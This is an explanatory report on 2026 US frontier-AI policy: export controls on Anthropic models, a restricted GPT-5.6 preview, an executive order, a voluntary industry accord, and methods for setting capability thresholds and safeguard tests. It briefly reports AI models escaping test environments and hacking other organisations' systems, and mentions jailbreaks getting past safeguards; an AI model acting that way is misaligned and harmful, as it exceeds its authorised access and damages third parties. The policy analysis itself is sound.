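Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday, June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Wednesday, July 1. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the June 26 letter as saying that Anthropic "has committed" to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models". That term meant only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not the executive order's category of covered frontier models. The June 30 letter extended the commitment to "future models". Nobody involved has publicly explained the change, but it came while Anthropic was trying to get its main commercial product back.

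Anthropic published its own list of four commitments on June 30. The table compares it with what journalists have quoted from the letters.

| | June 26 letter | June 30 letter | Anthropic's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both, plus "future models" | Early access only for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security |
| What Anthropic takes on | Work on protocols, standards and releases | The same, plus finding and fixing security risks and reporting malicious activity | Early access, information sharing, joint research, a common industry bar |
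| Who may use the models | Approved organisations, Mythos 5 only | No special licence needed for either model | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for an approved US group at first |
| How the government can reverse it | Lutnick may change the licence terms or the list | The department may reimpose controls | Not addressed |

The government required a fix for the bypass and made the commitments in the June 30 letter the basis for lifting the controls. Those commitments are short and general. The details come from Anthropic's post, which mixes new offers with work the company was already doing.

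Anthropic promised government testers early access, staff and computing power. It also promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and share its threat reports before publication. The common industry standard would be voluntary, and the proposed scale for jailbreak severity would accompany it. Anthropic gave no figures for any of these offers, such as a minimum number of testing days or an amount of computing power.

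The difference between what Anthropic must do and what it has offered to do is less clear than it looks. In the June 30 letter, Anthropic agreed to "work diligently" with the government on standards. If it later withdrew its offer of early access, Lutnick could easily call that a failure of diligence and bring the controls back. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that a change of circumstances would also be enough to bring them back, and that doesn't depend on anything Anthropic does.

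Anthropic had other reasons to be generous. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale. The risk that officials might switch off its models again could also hinder it.

Officials also kept their influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other domestic and foreign partners. Anthropic had consulted officials about Mythos customers before June too, but now both sides knew what could happen if they disagreed.

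### GPT-5.6, a limited release without an order

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House's cyber and science offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. It was the first time the American government had asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

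The preview began with around 20 companies on June 26, the same day Mythos 5 was partially cleared. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. In practice, OpenAI sent the government customer names and received feedback on them.

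By OpenAI's own standard, the model didn't need such tight limits, because Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, stayed below the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. In tests on the code behind Chrome and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. But the company wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

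Altman objected to how officials controlled access. He complained about the government "picking the customers" and posted that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". He told employees that OpenAI would work with the government and the rest of the industry on a more sustainable approach for later releases.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Legally that seems right, since no order or penalty backed the request, but refusing was still risky. Lutnick had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier, and a person familiar with that episode had told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." In July Kessler said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the executive order's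 process.

GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't name any, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly. In September he called the review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

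The request was much less disruptive than the order. The limited preview lasted 13 days, and no customer lost a tool they were already using. But other developers learned less from it. Anthropic described its new classifier and the drawbacks for users, whereas the "many changes" were not explained, so other companies can't copy them.

### What "future models" leaves open

Read literally, the June 30 promise covers every model Anthropic will ever build, including small, cheap ones that don't concern officials. Anthropic's own version offers early access only for models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", so someone has to decide what counts as a material advance. One official described a cruder threshold to Axios in June, saying that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. That threshold is defined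 by a product instead of a test score, and officials applied it to GPT-5.6 without publishing any measurement that put the two models on the same level.

The published parts of the agreement don't name a test. The only figure from the June negotiations is the block rate of over 99%, which measures how well one safeguard blocks one technique. A later model could have a different weakness, or be dangerous in biology instead of hacking, and the block rate would not help decide whether to release it.

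It is also hard to tell who decides. Lutnick signed the letters, at least two testing bodies judged the fixes, Bessent and Cairncross took part in the calls, and various agency heads approved the result. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick who could restore access, by what criteria, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted answers by June 26. On that day, Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that he had found the safeguards appropriate, but the published passages don't give his criteria.

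The quoted passages of the June 30 letter set no date for agreeing on the protocols and no limit on how long a review may take. Sources told Axios in early July that much work remained on a process with timelines and transparency standards. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, already lists two successors to Fable 5.

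## What do the June 2026 executive order and the September accord ask of developers?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, outlined the review process that Anthropic and officials were still working out in July. Under the order, developers can show their strongest models to the government before release. On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House accord, in which the companies promise to check themselves. Neither document penalizes a developer that does nothing.

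### How the order is meant to work

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to build two things. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the text doesn't mention CAISI. Axios reported that a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission.

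The executive order first calls for a classified benchmarking process, which tests and compares models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Under a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't separately name anyone to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Presumably the NSA does both.

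The second was a voluntary framework, designed with developers, under which a company could take three steps:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The first step is probably the most useful to a company training a successor model, because the company could learn that a review is likely while it can still change its launch plans. How useful it is depends on who runs the tests. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", but the order itself only has officials share their assessments with developers "as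 appropriate". If companies can run the benchmark themselves, they can check a model repeatedly during training; otherwise, they have to send in a model and wait.

The order says little about what officials should do with their 30 days. It doesn't mention a safety test, a written finding or a standard the model must meet. Its conditions on access mostly protect the developer, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

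The rest of the text suggests that the main aim was to give defenders a head start. The stated purpose of choosing partners together is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This aim fits what likely prompted the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. If attackers will soon have a similar model, a few weeks of patching beforehand are valuable even if nobody intends to stop the release.

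Section 3 would not cover a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded from the agencies involved and the lack of formal requirements that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly.

The section closes with a provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. A developer can therefore skip all three steps without breaking the order. However, the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic ten days later, taken under other powers, casts doubt on how voluntary the framework is in practice.

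### Thirty days before what?

Many news reports gave the wrong end point for the government's 30 days. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described testing up to 30 days before companies release their models to the public, and several other outlets wrote much the same. In the order's text, the period runs up to the model's release to "other trusted partners", which usually comes first. (The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner.)

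For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26 and to everyone else on July 9. If the framework had existed and OpenAI had used the full period, officials would have had access from May 27 under the order's wording. Under the version in the news reports, they would have had access from June 9, less than three weeks before the partners. The order's wording would also let officials watch how a model performs in real companies throughout the partner stage, before the public gets it.

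Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give the government a model on Monday, send it to partners on Tuesday, and still be within the framework as the order describes it. The wording doesn't fit a model released straight to the public, because the thirty days are counted back from the release to partners. The framework itself may resolve these problems, but its text is secret.

### How the plan shrank

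The government considered much stronger requirements in the spring. Politico reported in May that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models, according to the Miami Herald. Tom's Hardware cited reports suggesting that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an order that would have been mandatory in an early, unsigned draft. Some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them.

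Sources at leading developers told Axios that the companies were cooperating. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the developers saw a partnership with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

By late May, the draft order was voluntary for developers. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared it with the final order and found them nearly identical. Both ruled out mandatory licensing and measured the government's access period back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", but the draft allowed up to 90 days of access.

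The White House invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it, then abruptly called off the event. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) Trump's public explanation, which is compatible with Lennett's account, was that he didn't want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

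Developers had reason to object to a 90-day review, even a voluntary one. The much stronger Mythos Preview came only about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, so a full review could have lasted longer than a model remained its developer's best. A company might also have doubted that it could refuse a review in practice.

Officials also disagreed with each other. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relays a Politico account of three camps. Sacks favoured fewer obstacles to innovation, while Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look, which is close to what Trump signed. The National Cyber Director's office reportedly drafted much of the order, according to Horizon Launchpad's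 *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*.

Senior aides then persuaded Trump that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. He approved the revised order on the evening of June 1, and aides wrote the final wording the next morning, according to two officials cited in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The revised order shortened the 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance.

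The lobbying in late May took 60 days off a review that companies could already decline. Politico called the shorter period "the AI industry's latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). If the reports about the early draft are right, the industry won a larger victory earlier, when the review went from mandatory to voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the signed order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", which is hard to dispute as a description of what it requires from developers.

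### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies had until August 1 to finish. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that negotiations were under way in early July. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use advanced models inside the United States and abroad. An announcement was possible within a week, but the work continued up to the deadline.

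Developers continued to take part in reviews while officials were still writing the process. GPT-5.6 went through one, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. They could see the rules early and try to change them, while smaller rivals could not. On August 3, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three.

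A wider staff-level meeting took place the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. This seems to conflict with Nolan's report that only a handful of companies took part in the discussion. Perhaps few companies helped with the draft and more saw the result.

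The text may not have been final. Forlini's sources described the meeting as a review of the current draft, and people there suggested a further event about the proposal. The White House official may have used "complete" to mean only that a full draft existed by August 1.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three sources who said the White House had no plan to publish the framework and would give details only to the companies taking part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

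The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is also classified. There is a decent case for keeping the threshold secret, because publishing it would show foreign governments which hacking abilities the NSA worries about and might tempt developers to train a model to score just below it. The framework is unclassified, but the White House chose not to release it. The official explained that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The reasons for keeping the threshold secret don't apply to rules about how long a review lasts or who signs a nondisclosure agreement.

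Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from the order, which says it should set the terms for government access and a way to choose trusted partners. Journalists have added little beyond the undefined "state-of-the-art" label that Nolan reported. Axios' sources said the August 4 meeting discussed open-source models, which anyone can download and run, but they didn't elaborate. That subject would be important because once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

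Much of what a developer would most want to know is still not public, including whether officials must give an answer by the end of the 30 days and what happens if they find a serious problem on day 29. It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government didn't respond. As of early December, the text seems to have been neither officially released nor leaked.

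### The September accord

By September, the most alarming incidents were of a kind the order wasn't written for. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents happened during testing inside the companies, whereas Section 3 of the order covers the period shortly before a release, when a developer has a model ready to show.

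According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), developers Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said in mid-September that AI development needed to slow down. Trump resisted a slowdown, and on September 29 he invited industry leaders to the White House and announced the accord instead.

The accord is about a page long, plus signatures. It asks each company for what it calls "four layers of controls and audits", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording of each:

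- The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
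- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

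Unlike the order, the accord covers biological and chemical risks and applies during training, when a model may already be able to do damage. It is also better suited to future models because it concerns how a company works rather than how a particular model scores. For example, a company can set up an audit team before it knows what its next model will be able to do.

Its weakness is the phrase "operating as intended", because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its policy without judging whether the policy is good. In the invented hospital example, the developer and officials agreed that a model was too risky if it helped more than 20 in 100 novices break into the network. Suppose a company set that number at 60 on its own. If it ran the test properly, got a result of 31 and followed its own rule, the controls would pass. The audit would still be useful for catching companies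 that ignore their policies.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism either. Duball reported that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. His remark about outsiders is odd, because the accord asks companies to hire outside auditors, and government testers had been examining these models for more than two years.

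### Who signed, and who didn't

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Altman was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day.

The sixth signatory was Musk, and news reports disagree about which company he signed for. Free Press Journal and Duball name xAI, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) places him at SpaceX, the name the White House used in December. Both names refer to the developer of the Grok models, because Musk had combined xAI with his rocket company earlier in the year. The Associated Press story by Huamani and Chan calls the business "SpaceXAI".

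Microsoft and Amazon are the most conspicuous companies that did not sign the accord. Both signed the 2023 commitments to the Biden administration. Microsoft also has a testing agreement with CAISI and attended the August 4 meeting, and a jailbreak by Amazon's researchers set off the June controls. Smaller American developers did not sign either. The accord says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", but only the six signatories have made specific commitments.

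The signatories don't all agree on what they signed. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg, who had reportedly helped to stop the May draft, also told reporters "this is a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected self-regulation altogether and argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

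The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was friendlier to the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) wrote that it "charts a path toward a self-regulation standard" and was in many ways a positive step, but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londoño had been warier of the June order, criticising the provision that gives officials a part in choosing who gets early access. These views are consistent, since the accord leaves such choices to the companies. That difference is also a good reason for people who worry more about the companies than about the government to prefer the order.

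### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On October 4, Trump announced a task force to take the work further, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Days later, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

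*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, including biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

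According to a White House account of the meeting, the members didn't discuss any new laws or rules. But in a message to AI companies that week, the leaders warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They didn't say what would happen to a company that gave late notice.

On December 3 the task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates. The White House published them that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out on December 6:

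| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

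These dates are an improvement, because by New Year anyone can ask whether each company has hired an auditor. Meeting all the dates remains voluntary, and the last one is only an aim.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on December 31, meet the hiring deadline and receive its first report a year later. The technical controls have no shared completion date either, since each company will announce its own timeline. The published deadlines also don't include one for giving audit results to the government or the public.

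The sequence is also a little strange, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls. Until those standards exist, an auditor can inspect and advise but has little to audit against. According to a Chinese account of the meeting, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the companies and the task force also hadn't fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor. The accord had named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so they may still need to settle what else belongs on the list, or how much detail each area needs.

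### The two instruments side by side

| | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government agencies, using a process in which the NSA director has the final say | The company, with an auditor that it hires |
| Against what standard | A classified benchmark and threshold for hacking ability | The company's own minimum standards, due by January 31, 2027 |
| Who sees the result | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | The company's internal teams and a committee of its board |
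| What follows from a bad one | The model counts as covered, and its developer may offer early access | The company is supposed to fix the problem |

A bad result under the order is a high score, which shows that a model is powerful and may please its developer, while a bad result under the accord shows that a company's controls have failed. Neither document requires a developer to delay a release because of a bad result.

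Neither the order nor the accord fully covers the June dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic thought the model's safeguards were good enough and the Commerce Department didn't. The order's benchmark would have measured how well the model could hack, but not its safeguards. Officials using their 30 days might well have found Amazon's technique before the launch, but section 3 wouldn't have helped them decide whether it was serious enough to hold the model back. An auditor under the accord would have examined the safeguards, but would have judged them by Anthropic's own standard and reported to Anthropic's board.

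## How can a test and a threshold be written for a model that does not yet exist?

A standard for an unbuilt model has to describe the harm instead of the model. Nobody can list the weaknesses of a model still in training, but officials can already describe a harm, such as a novice attacker breaking into a hospital network, and define what counts as a break-in. They can also decide in advance how much effort testers will make and what action will follow from each score.

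The safety frameworks that many developers promised at the Seoul summit work this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes their common parts. Each developer identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. Every Forum member has published such a framework and treats advanced hacking as a key risk. The Forum concedes that thresholds for hacking can be hard to set and test.

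### From a harm to a release condition

A useful description of a harm specifies the attacker as well as the damage, because a model that helps novices a great deal may add nothing for a professional. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers can work out whom to recruit from that description, but not from a phrase like "dangerous hacking ability".

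The next step is to choose tasks that stand in for the harm. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, from red-teaming, where experts change their approach as the model responds, and from controlled studies, which compare people working with and without the model. A controlled study comes closest to the real harm, but it needs many participants and a lot of time. A benchmark is easy to repeat, so it would be sensible to run it on every new version and keep the controlled study for versions that do well on it.

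Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into a test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) noted that developers were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use to raise their models' abilities, so the same model may do better when it is given more computing power to think longer. The number of attempts also affects the result. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten tries. Testers who allowed only one try would most likely have concluded that it couldn't do it, but a real attacker can try ten times. The standard should therefore fix the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and set them near what a determined attacker could use.

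The threshold needs a rule that accounts for chance. In the invented hospital test, the threshold was 20 break-ins per 100 novices. A model that would enable 24% of all novices to break in has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring below 20 in a trial with 100 people. If officials want 95% confidence that the true rate is below 20%, they must require 13 break-ins or fewer. That stricter limit reduces the risk to hospitals from a model that passes by luck, but it increases the developer's risk of failing by chance with a model whose true rate is below 20%.

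Written out in full, the invented standard might look like this:

| Decision | What the standard says |
|---|---|
| Harm | A novice breaks into a hospital network |
| Task | A mock network, with 100 novices using the model and 100 working without it |
| Effort | Safeguards off, common hacking tools, 40 hours for each novice |
| Threshold | 20 novices in 100 get in with the model's help |
| Safeguard test | With safeguards on, fewer than 8 in 100 get in, and testers find no jailbreak that enables a wide range of attacks |
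| Result below the threshold | General sale |
| Result at or above it, safeguards pass | General sale with the safeguards on |
| Result at or above it, safeguards fail | Trusted partners only |

None of these rows mentions a particular model, so the developer and the government can agree on all of them during training.

### Compute as a trigger

The hospital study is too expensive to run on every model, so a simpler criterion has to determine which models undergo it. The traditional choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is attractive for rules about future models because the developer knows the figure, at least roughly, before training starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

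That threshold would now miss many models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high.

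In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the threshold. So a 10^26 rule might still cover the models that worried officials in June, but it would miss others close behind them.

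A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective every year as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would have to guess the rate of improvement, and the lower threshold would gradually cover many more developers.

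Epoch AI, a research group, points to another gap in the usual count of compute. Developers increasingly rely on distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and on training data that other models generate. These methods can take a lot of compute that the count leaves out. A distilled model might therefore have a low compute count but much of the larger model's ability.

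Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since a company with more of it can run more experiments. That is a reason to monitor companies with large amounts of compute, but compute is a poor way to sort individual models.

### Loss and measured capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

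Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't capture the gains from later training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains. GPT-4.5 scored only 137, although its loss was clearly lower than that of all three. A cap on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through.

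Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the losses in this comparison are OpenAI's own, and Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. The criticism applies less to Pachocki's full proposal, which also includes other measurements. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so setting a common limit would first require a common text for models to predict. A limit might also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

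Kaplan prefers to combine several measurements: a capability score taken after all training, the results of tests in which models try to get past safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's example of a capability score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on Ho and colleagues' method of placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model must be higher on the scale to do well on a harder benchmark. Officials can therefore compare two models that never took the same tests, and can set a threshold above the level of every existing model.

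But a threshold on this scale is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI puts o3 at about 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, while o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version. A threshold of 148 would therefore cover o3 only on Anthropic's version. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so o3's 90% interval spans nearly three months of progress.

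A general score is also a poor measure of any one danger, because a model with an average overall score could still be unusually good at biology. The index is better suited to deciding which models need the hospital study than to replacing it.

### The moving baseline

Officials could also look at how much a model adds to tools that people can already get, rather than at the total. Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison in the Fable 5 dispute, when it showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The comparison is reasonable because withholding a model achieves little if attackers have an equally good one.

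However, the comparison changes whenever somebody releases a better public tool. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. By September, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run, had strong abilities of the same kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

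Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making a free competitor look dangerous. But CAISI had published its own assessment 12 days earlier and also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The delay of about five months was still useful, because trusted partners used Mythos Preview in that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

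Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule restricts any model that lets at least 15 more novices per 100 break in than the best public tool does. In spring, the best public tool lets 5 break in, so a successor that lets 31 break in adds 26 and goes only to trusted partners. In autumn, someone publishes an open-weight model that lets 25 break in. The successor now adds only 6, so its developer can sell it to everyone, even though the successor hasn't changed and hospitals are in more danger than they were in spring.

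Break-ins can also increase in small steps that each comply with the rule. If each new model adds 10 break-ins to the last model's total, the number rises from 5 to 15, 25 and then 35. The least careful developer in the world also sets the baseline for the rest.

A fixed threshold has the opposite fault, since it would keep the successor restricted, and out of defenders' hands, long after attackers had something just as good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. One workable approach would be to use the fixed threshold to determine whether a model needs testing and safeguards, and the model's gain over public tools to determine how tightly to restrict access. Either way, the standard should state the date of the baseline and who updates it.

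### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers try 300 attacks on a safeguard and none works. The true failure rate is probably not zero, so how high could it be?

If the failure rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attacks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers therefore need 300 attacks without a failure to support a bound of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 3 million for one in a million.

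Such a test often rejects good safeguards. A safeguard that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 300 attacks without a failure. Officials could allow for this by running more trials and tolerating a few failures. With one failure allowed, they would need about 475 trials to support the same 1% bound.

Repeated tests make it more likely that a weak safeguard will pass by luck. A safeguard that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a single test. If a developer submits ten slightly different versions, each equally weak, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. So a standard has to limit retests or require more trials each time.

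The bound also depends on future attacks resembling the ones in the test, but attackers look for cases where the model fails. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are also much weaker evidence than 300 different tricks, because the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, the overall failure rate from last month's test is a poor guide to how often people who copy it will succeed.

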